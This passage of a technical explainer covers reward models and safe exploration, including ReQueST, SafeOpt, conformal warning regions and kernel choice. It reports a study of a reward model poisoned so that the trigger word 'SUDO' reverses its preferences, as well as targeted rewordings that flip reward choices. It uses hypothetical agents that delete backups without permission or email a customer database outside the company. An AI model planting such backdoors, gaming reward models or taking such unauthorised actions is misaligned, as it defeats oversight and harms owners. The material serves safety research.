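| Choice of comparisons | 1,400 comparisons, average of 3 runs | 3,500 comparisons, 1 run |
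|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 56.1 | 54.9 |
| α = 0 | 59.6 | 58.7 |
| α = 0.2 | 58.5 | 58.9 |
| α = 0.5 | 59.7 | 61.6 |
| α = 0.8 | 57.7 | 61.5 |
| α = 1 | 59.3 | 63.5 |

Every setting beat random pairs at both budgets. With 1,400 comparisons, the choice of α made little difference. With 3,500, favouring strong rivals did best, which Cercola and colleagues attribute to the reward model having less left to explore. This is plausible but based on a single run. Accuracy with random pairs fell by about a point even with two and a half times as many labels, so differences of a point or two are probably noise.

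On a standard two-dimensional optimisation problem, where the team could complete 38 runs, α = 0.5 needed the fewest questions. In ten dimensions, a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 questions, while Bayesian RLHF used all 4,000 it was allowed.

These results show that well-chosen questions can reduce the number of labels needed for familiar kinds of request. The training and test requests came from the same dataset, so the results don't show that the method extends a reward model to new kinds of behaviour. Raters also judge only responses that the current language model writes, so they won't be asked about deleting a backup if the model never proposes it.

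### Labelling behaviour before it happens

Reddy and colleagues' method, ReQueST, removes that restriction by constructing the behaviour to ask about. It has three steps:

1. Random actions in a training environment provide data for a model of how the environment works.
2. An optimiser uses this model to invent trajectories, and a person labels each step in them as good, neutral or unsafe. An ensemble of classifiers learns from the labels.
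3. An agent plans its actions using the learned rewards.

The optimiser maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where τ is a trajectory, J estimates how useful a label for it would be, and p is its probability under the environment model. A high λ keeps the trajectories realistic. Each of the four versions of J favours a different kind of trajectory: those on which the ensemble disagrees, those with high predicted reward, those with low predicted reward, and those far from the ones already labelled. Trajectories with low predicted reward provide examples of unsafe behaviour, which are rare in ordinary data.

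One experiment used a navigation task on a square map, with the goal near the lower left corner and a trap near the upper right. During training the agent started in the lower left corner, so it rarely came near the trap. During testing it started in the upper right corner and had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

The first labels came from demonstrations that moved up and to the right into the goal. The reward model extrapolated that going further in that direction would be even better, so it scored the far corner highest. ReQueST's search for high rewards therefore produced questions about that corner, and the answer "neutral" corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

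After training, ReQueST's reward model recognised all of the unsafe states, and its agent never entered the trap. Two baselines, which could only get labels for states the agent reached during training, recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

The comparison was set up to favour ReQueST, and Reddy and colleagues call part of it a sanity check. They programmed the environment's dynamics by hand, and a program with access to the true rewards answered the questions. They also set λ to 0, so a question could show a jump from the starting corner to any point on the map. A simpler method that asked about random points also learned the map, but needed more questions, so most of ReQueST's advantage over the baselines came from being able to ask about places the agent hadn't been. When training and test conditions were the same, ReQueST did no better than the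 baselines, and sometimes worse.

The usefulness of each type of question depended on the task. In navigation, leaving out the uncertain trajectories hurt accuracy, but leaving out any other single type didn't. In a car-racing game, leaving out the low-reward trajectories was most harmful, because the car seldom left the road unless the optimiser searched for trajectories in which it did.

The racing game also showed how much ReQueST depends on its simulator. The game's states are images, and the optimiser at first produced trajectories that people couldn't have understood, even with a high λ. The team had to start each trajectory from a real image and let the learned dynamics determine what followed. Those dynamics are hard to learn in complicated environments, and collecting the data with random actions may cause accidents. Reddy and colleagues suggest using safe demonstrations instead,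 but a model trained only on those may simulate accidents poorly. A person who labels simulated office work can't warn an agent against deleting a backup if the simulator doesn't represent what happens when someone later needs it.

### Expanding from known safe behaviour

Without a good simulator, the only way to get a label may be to let the system act, which could do harm. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, chooses trials that a Gaussian process predicts will be safe. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended it to robots with several safety requirements, such as a minimum distance from obstacles.

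SafeOpt starts from at least one setting that is known to be safe. It allows another setting x only if

μ(x) − b·σ(x) ≥ T,

where μ and σ are the posterior mean and standard deviation of the safety score, T is the safety threshold and b sets the level of caution. The left-hand side is the lower confidence bound. The original algorithm also used a known limit on how fast the safety score can change, which some popular versions drop, according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024).

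Suppose one setting gets a safety score of +1 in a test. The prior mean is 0, the prior variance is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, T is 0 and b is 2. With a squared-exponential kernel, the lower confidence bound is 0.31 at the tested setting and falls to 0 at a distance of 0.33 length scales, so the algorithm may try anything up to that distance. A second test at the edge of this region would move the edge out to 0.66 if the score were also +1, or back to 0.20 if it were 0.

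SafeOpt considers two groups of allowed settings. Potential maximisers are those that might perform best, and potential expanders are those whose test could enlarge the safe region. To find the expanders, *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adds an imaginary test result at a setting's upper confidence bound and checks whether any new settings would then count as safe. The algorithm then tests the most uncertain setting in the two groups, as *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) explains. That setting is usually on the edge of the safe region, so the region grows outwards.

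Here too, choosing what to test by uncertainty alone is wasteful. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) finds that a rule that only explores keeps testing near the edge of the region long after the region has stopped growing. A rule that only looks for the best setting can stop expanding the region too early and miss a better setting outside it. The paper's method alternates between exploring and looking for the best setting.

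SafeOpt guarantees that, with high probability, no trial in the series breaks a safety requirement. This guarantee depends on the Gaussian process modelling the safety score well, and a misspecified kernel can invalidate it. Berkenkamp and colleagues promise only the best setting the algorithm can reach safely from its starting point, which may not be the best safe setting overall.

Li and colleagues' bound on safety confidence limits how far such a region can extend beyond its labels. With the parameters of their ten-label example and a squared-exponential kernel, the bound is Φ(2.004), or 97.7%, if the kernel value between a new setting and every label is at most 0.002. The kernel falls to 0.002 at a distance of √(2 ln 500), or 3.53, length scales. If the developer requires slightly more than 97.7% confidence, SafeOpt can't approve any setting more than 3.53 length scales from all ten labels.

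The safe region usually extends much less far than the theorem's limit. In the example with a single label of +1, the limit is 1.89 length scales, but the safe region extended only 0.33. Additional requirements shrink it further, because a setting has to meet all of them.

SafeOpt therefore can't cross a wide gap between two safe regions. If chat answers and file deletions were ten length scales apart, no realistic number of chat labels would be enough for it to classify even a harmless deletion as safe. The developer would need an example of a safe deletion, or a series of safe behaviours between the two regions. Borrowing data from a related task, as Li and colleagues did, helps only if the two tasks are correlated.

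### A warning region around labelled failures

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses human labels to mark what is dangerous instead of what is safe. A person watches a robot and stops it when its behaviour looks unsafe. The method records the robot's state at that moment as an error state, and raises a warning whenever the robot comes within a distance r of any recorded error state.

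The developer chooses r using conformal prediction, a rank-based statistical technique. For each of the N error states, the developer measures the distance to its nearest neighbour among the others, then sorts these distances from smallest to largest. To miss at most a fraction ε of future errors, the developer sets r to the distance at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. With 25 error states and ε = 0.2, that is position 21. The method works because a new error state from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 25 error states, the smallest miss rate it can guarantee is 1/26, or about 4%.

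This guarantee holds for any measure of distance, even if the kernel or length scale is wrong, although a poor measure causes more false alarms. But it is an average over possible sets of training data, so a particular set of 25 error states may do better or worse. It also doesn't limit how many warnings are false.

SafeOpt forbids any behaviour too far from its labels, whereas the conformal method in its simplest form raises no warning about such behaviour, because it is far from every recorded failure. A second version of the conformal method also uses safe examples and compares the distance to the nearest failure with the distance to the nearest safe state. This version gave fewer false alarms in tests, but its guarantee still covers only failures like the recorded ones.

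The guarantee covers the errors of the original policy under the original conditions. In one simulation, a quadcopter whose controller had no information about the obstacles in a room crashed in 52% of its flights. Feldman and colleagues built a warning region with ε = 0.1. When they made the controller avoid the region at all times, the quadcopter still crashed in 32% of flights, because the change led to new kinds of crashes outside the region. When they instead intervened only if the planned path entered the region, steering the quadcopter towards a recorded safe flight, it crashed in 14%. Each figure comes from 50 flights.

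A developer who trains a language model to avoid a learned region of bad behaviour would face the same problem. Training changes the policy, so the new policy's errors no longer come from the distribution that the guarantee covers.

New kinds of failure also weaken it. Let d be the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of errors, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they don't overlap. The warning region then covers at least

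1 − ε − (N/(N + 1))·(2d − d²)

of the new errors. If half of them are of a kind missing from the data, d is at most 0.5, and with 25 error states a guarantee of 95% drops to 23%. In simulations, misses rose sharply when the quadcopter met obstacles on a side of the room that the data had left out. When a quarter of the training flights had started on that side, the miss rate stayed near its target.

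One of the paper's authors supplied all the human labels. In one experiment, this person watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. The warnings reflect how cautious the labeller is, so another person might produce a different region. When labellers disagree, the team suggests building a region for each and warning if the robot enters either.

### Behaviour that people can't judge

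All of these methods assume that a person, or a measurement used in place of one, can tell good behaviour from bad. Most of the experiments avoided testing this with people by using simulated users, another reward model or automatic collision checks. Where a person did judge, they had to see whether a drone was about to miss a gate or fly under a table.

Many of the behaviours that developers most need labelled are hard to judge. Reddy and colleagues give the examples of managing a public transport system and choosing a sequence of drug treatments, where a person may be unable to tell whether the agent is doing well. An agent's work on a large codebase could be similar, since a change may look sensible but cause a failure months later.

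Choosing questions more cleverly doesn't correct mistakes that raters make consistently. SafeOpt's guarantee assumes that its measurement errors average out to zero, which isn't true if a rater is fooled in the same way each time. Further questions would then make the model more confident in the wrong answer. The conformal guarantee covers only failures that the labeller would recognise, so a harm that the labeller always overlooks never counts as an error state.

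Reddy and colleagues suggest combining ReQueST with methods that help people evaluate complex behaviour, such as recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems trained on easier tasks assist the evaluator. These systems would then have to help reliably in evaluating behaviour that nobody has yet judged.

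## When distance between features misleads

A kernel that fades with distance gives similar scores to nearby behaviours and neutral scores to those far from the labelled examples. This helps only if behaviours close in feature space deserve similar scores and unfamiliar behaviour lies far from the labels. A Gaussian process can't check either condition, because its formulas compare behaviours only through the kernel. Liu and colleagues state that their guarantee for SNGP assumes a suitable measure of distance between inputs. For two sentences, this measure should reflect similarity of meaning rather than the number of edits that separate them, and the method does not supply it.

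### The same command with and without permission

Suppose an agent runs a command that deletes a company's old backups. In one transcript the owner has told it to go ahead, and in another the owner has told it to wait. The transcripts are thousands of words long and differ in one sentence, so their hidden states may be close together, say 0.2 length scales apart. The squared-exponential kernel between them is then e^(−0.02), or 0.98. A rater has given the authorised deletion +1. With a prior mean of 0, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, as in the earlier examples, the model gives the unauthorised deletion a score of 0.98/1.1, or +0.89, with a variance of 0.13. People would give it −1, more than five standard deviations lower.

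A penalty for uncertainty doesn't fix this, because the model's uncertainty is low here. Hahami and colleagues' formula with β = 0.1 would subtract 0.63 and leave the unauthorised deletion at +0.26. SafeOpt, with the settings used earlier, would classify it as safe to try.

A single label on the second case helps only a little. If a rater gives the unauthorised deletion −1, the two scores become +0.17 and −0.17, because each label affects the neighbouring behaviour's score almost as much as its own. Five labels on each deletion move the scores to ±0.50, and it takes about 45 on each to reach ±0.90. With a length scale ten times shorter, one label on each would be enough. But every other label would then also reach only a tenth as far, so even in a space of three features, covering the same region would take about a thousand times as many labels.

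A better solution is to give authorisation its own feature with a short length scale. The developer then has to either know that authorisation matters and be able to read it reliably from a transcript, or have enough labelled examples with and without authorisation for the model to learn that length scale.

### Rewording that reverses a preference

The opposite error is milder in a Gaussian process. If rewording a good answer moves it far from the labelled version, the label has little effect on the new wording's score, which returns to neutral. But the variance also rises, so the developer can see that the model has little relevant data, which an ordinary reward model would not show.

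*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) measures how easily edits meant to preserve meaning can reverse an ordinary reward model's choice. The researchers started from pairs the model had ranked correctly. In one test, they found the five tokens in each response that most affected the result and had GPT-4o reword the text at those points. They repeated this up to 15 times, stopping when the choice flipped. In another test, they added a stock warning to the better response and a stock endorsement to the worse one, trying up to five pairs of phrases. The table gives results, in per cent, on pairs from Anthropic's harmlessness data. The last two columns show the share of flipped choices corrected by the better of the study's two repairs for added phrases.

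| Reward model | Flipped by rewording | Flipped by added phrases | Repaired, rewording | Repaired, added phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 41.0 | 36.0 | 20.5 | 81.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 37.8 | 33.1 | 33.3 | 95.2 |
| Beaver 7B | 53.2 | 76.0 | 65.3 | 100.0 |
| Poisoned 7B | 30.7 | 26.6 | 26.6 | 92.0 |

Someone had corrupted the last model's training data so that the word "SUDO" in a request would reverse the model's preferences. The word did so in 92.5% of pairs.

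The flip rates come from a targeted search for weak points, so ordinary rewording would flip far fewer choices. The two Skywork models had agreed with the human labels on only about 62% and 64% of the original pairs, which suggests that many of their correct choices were close calls. The edits also sometimes changed something that matters. In one published example, the reworded version of the better answer begins with a breezy "Wow", and adding a warning about a response's own safety also changes the response slightly. Even so, training a policy also involves searching for whatever raises its score, and may find the same weak points.

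The researchers then trained a small classifier to tell flipped pairs from unedited ones, using hidden states from a middle layer. For reworded harmlessness pairs, its accuracy was only 51% to 56%. The edits had changed the model's choice, but the classifier could barely distinguish the resulting hidden states from those of unedited pairs. Uncertainty estimates based on distance between hidden states might therefore be too low for these pairs, although the study didn't compute any.

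Accuracy rose to between 92% and 95% when the classifier used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, here 16,384, most of them zero. Ideally, each number stands for one recognisable concept. Part of the gain may simply come from when the averaging was done. The autoencoder processed each token separately before the researchers averaged over the response, but they averaged the raw hidden states directly, which can blur a change at a few tokens. The classifier also seems to have learned something about GPT-4o's style, because its accuracy on one model fell from 94.6% to 72.5% when Claude did the rewording.

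The repair in the table adds a weighted sum of the autoencoder's features to the reward model's score. This correction is trained to restore the right order in edited pairs and to stay near zero on unedited ones. It worked well against added phrases, including most of those with wording that was not in its training data. It corrected fewer than half of the reworded pairs for three of the four models, and it reversed between 2% and 15% of the choices that had been right. A second repair suppresses the 200 features that edits activate most. Suppressing 200 random features worked about as well for rewording (34.8% versus 35.4%) on the one model where the researchers checked. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* attributes the weak results to the fact that rewording shifts features that also carry legitimate meaning.

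### Feature collapse

The two transcripts in the backup example were similar to begin with, but a network can also erase large differences. Preference training does nothing to preserve differences that never helped to predict a label, so the layers may shrink them until a new behaviour has almost the same hidden state as a familiar one.

For example, a rater gives +1 to an agent for emailing a weekly report to a colleague, and the agent later emails the customer database to an outside address. If the two actions are three length scales apart, the new one scores +0.01 with a variance of 1.00. If the network places them only 0.1 length scales apart, it scores +0.90 with a variance of 0.10, which is too low to prompt human review. An ensemble of heads on the same hidden states would also miss the problem, because each head receives nearly the same input for both actions.

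SNGP counters collapse with spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can shrink the distance between two of its inputs. In the first layer, those inputs are numbers that encode words and their positions, so two transcripts that differ in one sentence start out close, and spectral normalisation does nothing to move them apart.

It also can't preserve every difference. A 500-token response enters a typical network as about two million numbers, but the reward head receives only about 4,000, so the network has to discard most of the detail. And it preserves differences only within the layers that use it, so in Xu and colleagues' reward model it couldn't recover differences lost in the blocks before the last one.

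Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found a related problem in models that place a Bayesian linear layer on top of learned features. With the usual training, these models could drastically underestimate their uncertainty where data was sparse, including in gaps between groups of training examples. Lorsung proposes training the features together with several extra prediction heads, which the developer discards afterwards. The heads all fit the training data, but a penalty pushes them to disagree away from it, which forces the features to keep differences that the labels alone wouldn't have preserved. The tests used small regression problems, so it is unclear how well the idea would work in a language model.

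### Distance in thousands of dimensions

Suppose a hidden state has d features that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The squared difference between two inputs averages 2 per feature, so their squared distance is about 2d and the kernel value is about

exp(−2d/(2ℓ²)) = exp(−d/ℓ²).

With d = 4,096 and a length scale of 10, the typical kernel value is e^(−41), or about 10⁻¹⁸. Even the nearest of 300,000 labelled responses would typically have a kernel value below 10⁻¹⁵. The model therefore gives nearly every new input a neutral score with full variance, even an ordinary cooking question when it was trained on cooking questions. It looks very cautious because it has learned almost nothing it can apply to new inputs.

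The usual remedy is to make ℓ grow with √d. If ℓ = √d, which is 64 here, the kernel value for a typical pair is e^(−1), or 0.37, however many features there are. But if the features are independent, distances hardly vary: the squared distance averages 8,192 with a standard deviation of 181. Most kernel values therefore lie between 0.36 and 0.38, and every label has about the same influence on every behaviour. If 80% of a large set of labels are +1 and the rest are −1, the model scores any new behaviour near the average label, +0.6, instead of near neutral, with a variance of about 0.63.

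The model would also fail to detect an extreme value of one important feature. A behaviour five standard deviations from average on that feature has an expected squared distance only 24 higher than usual, well within the normal spread of 181.

Distances are more informative in real hidden states, because the features are correlated and most of their variation lies in fewer directions. If that variation were spread evenly over 50 directions, squared distances would vary by about 20% around their average instead of 2%, enough for the kernel to separate nearby responses from distant ones. A developer can check this by measuring the distances between labelled responses before choosing a length scale. Liu and colleagues observe that common kernels can't adapt to the structure hidden in high-dimensional data, so researchers usually let a network compress the data first, although this compression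 also makes feature collapse possible.

### A feature that never varied

If every labelled deletion had the owner's permission, the labels contain no information about deletions without it. Permission then contributes nothing to the distances between labelled behaviours, so the labels can't determine its length scale. Suppose the feature is 1 with permission and 0 without. If the developer leaves its length scale at 1, the kernel value between an unauthorised deletion and an otherwise identical labelled one is 0.61. If the length scale is 10, the value is 0.995 and the model treats the two as almost the same. Many developers also remove constant features before training, in which case the model can't distinguish the two deletions at all.

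*Inverse Reward Design* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, addresses this problem for reward functions that a person writes by hand. In its main example, a designer called Alice programs a robot to cross a map of grass, dirt and lava. She wants it to reach a target quickly and avoid the grass and lava. She writes a reward function that works well on a training map without lava, and the robot then has to cross one with lava.

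The method treats Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wanted on the training map, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible true reward function. Suppose the true value of stepping on lava could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal prior probabilities. No route on the training map crosses lava, so all three values explain Alice's choice equally well and their probabilities don't change. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises the average would take a shortcut through the lava, while one that plans for the worst case would go around it. In the experiments, combining this inference with risk-averse planning led the robot to avoid lava, even in versions where no feature stood for lava and the robot had to reason from raw observations.

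*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously: taking the worst case for each state, taking the worst case for each whole trajectory, or comparing each state's reward with that of some baseline features. The last option needs a reference point for the same reason that a neutral score does.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, inverse reward design can distinguish features that never came up from features that don't matter, but only if the observations differ. If the transcripts don't record who owns the backups, no calculation on them can show that ownership was never tested.

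### The wrong kernel or the wrong bound

If no standard kernel fits, a developer can learn one. In deep kernel learning, a neural network computes the features, a kernel compares them, and training adjusts all the network's weights to maximise the marginal likelihood. Up to a constant, the logarithm of that likelihood is

−½ yᵀK⁻¹y − ½ log det K,

where K now includes the noise. The first term measures how well the kernel fits the labels y, and the second penalises complexity. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2021), by Ober and colleagues, shows that this training can overfit more than an ordinary neural network does. A standard kernel has only a few settings, too few for this to matter much, but a deep kernel has as many as the network has weights. According to *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024), the objective tries to correlate all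 the data points, including those whose correlation is of no use for prediction.

The reason is disputed. K can be written as vC, where v is an overall scale and C contains the correlations between N labelled points. The best v is yᵀC⁻¹y/N, and substituting it turns the first term into the constant −N/2. Ober and colleagues conclude that the complexity penalty then dominates, and that training can reduce it by making points more correlated. *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (2025) objects that v also appears in the second term, so the substitution leaves −(N/2) log(yᵀC⁻¹y), which still depends on the labels.

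If two noise-free points have correlation ρ and equal labels, the objective reduces to ½ log((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)), which grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. If one label is +1 and the other −1, the sign reverses and the objective favours pushing the points apart. The labels therefore stop training from merging approved behaviour with disapproved behaviour, but merging approved behaviours with one another raises the objective, however different they are, and this could cause feature collapse. Ober and colleagues find that a fully Bayesian treatment of the network avoids the overfitting. Another option is to train the network in advance and freeze it, so that the marginal likelihood is used to set only a few numbers.

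Safe exploration needs a further assumption about the kernel. In SafeOpt, the level of caution b depends on an upper bound on the norm of the true safety score. The norm measures how sharply the score varies relative to the kernel. A score that has to be +1 at a single point can have a norm as low as 1, but one that is +1 for an authorised deletion and −1 for an unauthorised deletion 0.2 length scales away has a norm of at least 10. A developer who assumes a bound of 2 therefore rules out such a large difference between the two deletions before seeing any data.

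The bound strongly affects what the algorithm will try. In the earlier example, the safe region after a single test with a score of +1 reached 0.33 length scales with b = 2. It would reach 0.74 with b = 1 and only 0.03 with b = 3. *PACSBO* (2024) notes that too high a bound may be overly conservative and too low a bound may lead to unsafe trials.

Fiedler and colleagues, in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, know of no practical case where anyone has derived such a bound from realistic prior knowledge. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) reports that using an invalid bound led to significant safety violations in numerical experiments. It concludes that nobody can currently ensure that algorithms of this type are safe in practice while they depend on the bound.

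Fiedler and colleagues replace the norm with the largest possible measurement error and the fastest rate at which the safety score can change, which engineers may find easier to judge. For human approval, this maximum rate may be very high. In the backup example, the score changes by 2 over 0.2 length scales, so the maximum rate must be at least 10 per length scale. If the measurement error can be as large as 0.1, a test score of +1 then establishes safety only within 0.09 length scales of the tested behaviour.

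*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) describes this rate as about as hard to estimate as the norm. Like *PACSBO*, it estimates the norm from data instead, and it proves that the resulting algorithm is safe under the paper's assumptions. But an estimate based on chat answers may not show how sharply approval varies among actions that delete files.

### Kernels built from human similarity judgements

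Because the problem is how a model measures similarity, one proposal is to ask people which behaviours are similar and use their answers as the kernel. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), which appeared at NeurIPS in 2024.

The study used 50 short descriptions of actions, adapted from a dataset of ethical judgements. The actions included stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were, which gave more than 20 ratings for each of the 1,225 pairs. Another 200 people each rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten scales, such as morality, honesty, fairness or popularity, with 20 people per scale.

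The team also built similarity tables from 20 language models. For 16 of them, it measured the distances between the model's numerical representations of the descriptions. It asked the other four, all GPT models, to rate the similarity of each pair. A table's representational alignment is its rank correlation with the human table. Alignment was low, ranging from 0.06 to 0.40, and GPT-4 had the highest.

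Each table then served as the kernel of a simple learning agent. In the learning phase, the agent made 1,000 choices, each from a random selection drawn from 25 of the 50 actions. Its reward was the average human rating of the chosen action plus a little noise. In the test phase, it chose among the other 25 actions and learned nothing further. A choice counted as bad if people had rated the action below 50.

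Wynn and colleagues first ran more than 2,300 simulations with invented moral scores, using Gaussian-process regression, kernel regression and support vector regression. The more they corrupted the kernel, the worse all three methods did, and below a certain level of alignment the agents did worse than one that ignored similarity. This result follows partly from the design, because the uncorrupted kernel came directly from the scores the agents had to learn.

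With the human data, they used only kernel regression. Better-aligned kernels generalised better to unseen actions. For morality, alignment correlated at 0.63 with the average reward and at −0.69 with the number of bad choices. As the team's theory predicted, the similarities between new actions and labelled ones mattered most, with correlations of 0.77 and −0.77. The pattern held for nine of the ten scales. The exception was how difficult an action is, which the team suspects depends too much on the individual.

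The results for safety during learning are weaker. Average reward rose with alignment on all ten scales, but on four of them, including morality, better-aligned agents made slightly more bad choices. Wynn and colleagues explain that most of these choices scored just below the cutoff of 50 and that severely bad ones became rarer. The reported significance levels also look too strong. A correlation of 0.13 couldn't be significant with 20 kernels, so the tests must have counted repeated runs of the same kernel as separate evidence. A further experiment is more convincing. Performance improved for every model when the team gradually moved its table towards the human one.

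A control experiment compared the human kernel with one based only on the number of characters in each description. The table gives the number of bad choices out of 1,000.

| What the agent had to learn | Learning, human kernel | Learning, length kernel | Unseen actions, human kernel | Unseen actions, length kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 38 | 594 | 18 | 438 |
| Fairness | 15 | 530 | 3 | 430 |
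| Honesty | 35 | 633 | 75 | 547 |
| Compassion | 57 | 650 | 410 | 562 |
| Length of the description | 72 | 31 | 476 | 531 |

The choice of kernel matters, but the human kernel wasn't enough for every value. On unseen actions, it led to 410 bad choices for compassion and only 18 for morality. People may also rate two actions as similar partly because both are wrong. If so, the human kernel already contains some of the moral judgements the agent was supposed to learn.

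It is uncertain how far these results extend to current models. In a smaller test, nine chat models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o, two Gemma 2 models and one Llama 3.1 model, chose actions directly from a list of earlier rewards. Most averaged less than one immoral choice per run, which left little for alignment to explain, and the correlation between alignment and reward was only 0.1. These models had learned a lot about ordinary morality before the experiment began. The study used one-line descriptions, so it didn't test the harder task of telling apart two long agent transcripts. The GPT kernels also came from the models' prompted ratings, which may not match the distances between their hidden states.

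Human similarity ratings don't automatically solve the backup example either. People might rate the two deletions 90 out of 100 for similarity because the command is the same. With a kernel value of 0.9, the unauthorised deletion would score +0.82. Researchers would have to ask people how similar the deletions are in the respects that matter for approval, which is close to asking for approval directly.

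Raw similarity ratings may not form a valid kernel. If people rate the similarity of a and b at 0.9, b and c at 0.9, and a and c at 0, the Gaussian process assigns a negative variance to the combination f(a) − 1.4f(b) + f(c), which is impossible. Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, avoid this by giving each object a position in a space of a few dimensions and computing the kernel from the positions. They find the positions by asking people whether object a is more like b or c, choosing the questions that should be most informative. The computer never processes the objects themselves, but the kernel still reflected distinctions that depend on outside knowledge, such as vowels versus consonants among images of letters.

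However, the kernel covers only objects that people have already compared. Tamuz and colleagues typically asked about 35 questions per object, which together cost about $0.15. At that rate, covering 600,000 responses would cost $90,000, and judging a long transcript takes far more work than judging a floor tile. The greater difficulty is that an unfamiliar behaviour has no position until someone compares it with others, and a developer who can ask a person 35 questions about it could instead ask whether it is acceptable. The comparisons are worth the extra effort mainly if they serve many purposes, as when Wynn and colleagues learned ten scales from one table.

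A network trained to predict people's similarity ratings could estimate how new behaviours relate to others without further ratings. But it would have to generalise from the rated pairs to behaviour that nobody has compared, and it could fail in the same ways as a reward model. Wynn and colleagues suggest a more modest use of the ratings, to compare candidate models by how well their similarities match people's. A developer could do this with a few hundred rated pairs before choosing which model's hidden states to build a kernel on, provided some of the pairs are as unlike chat as the behaviour the reward model will have to score.
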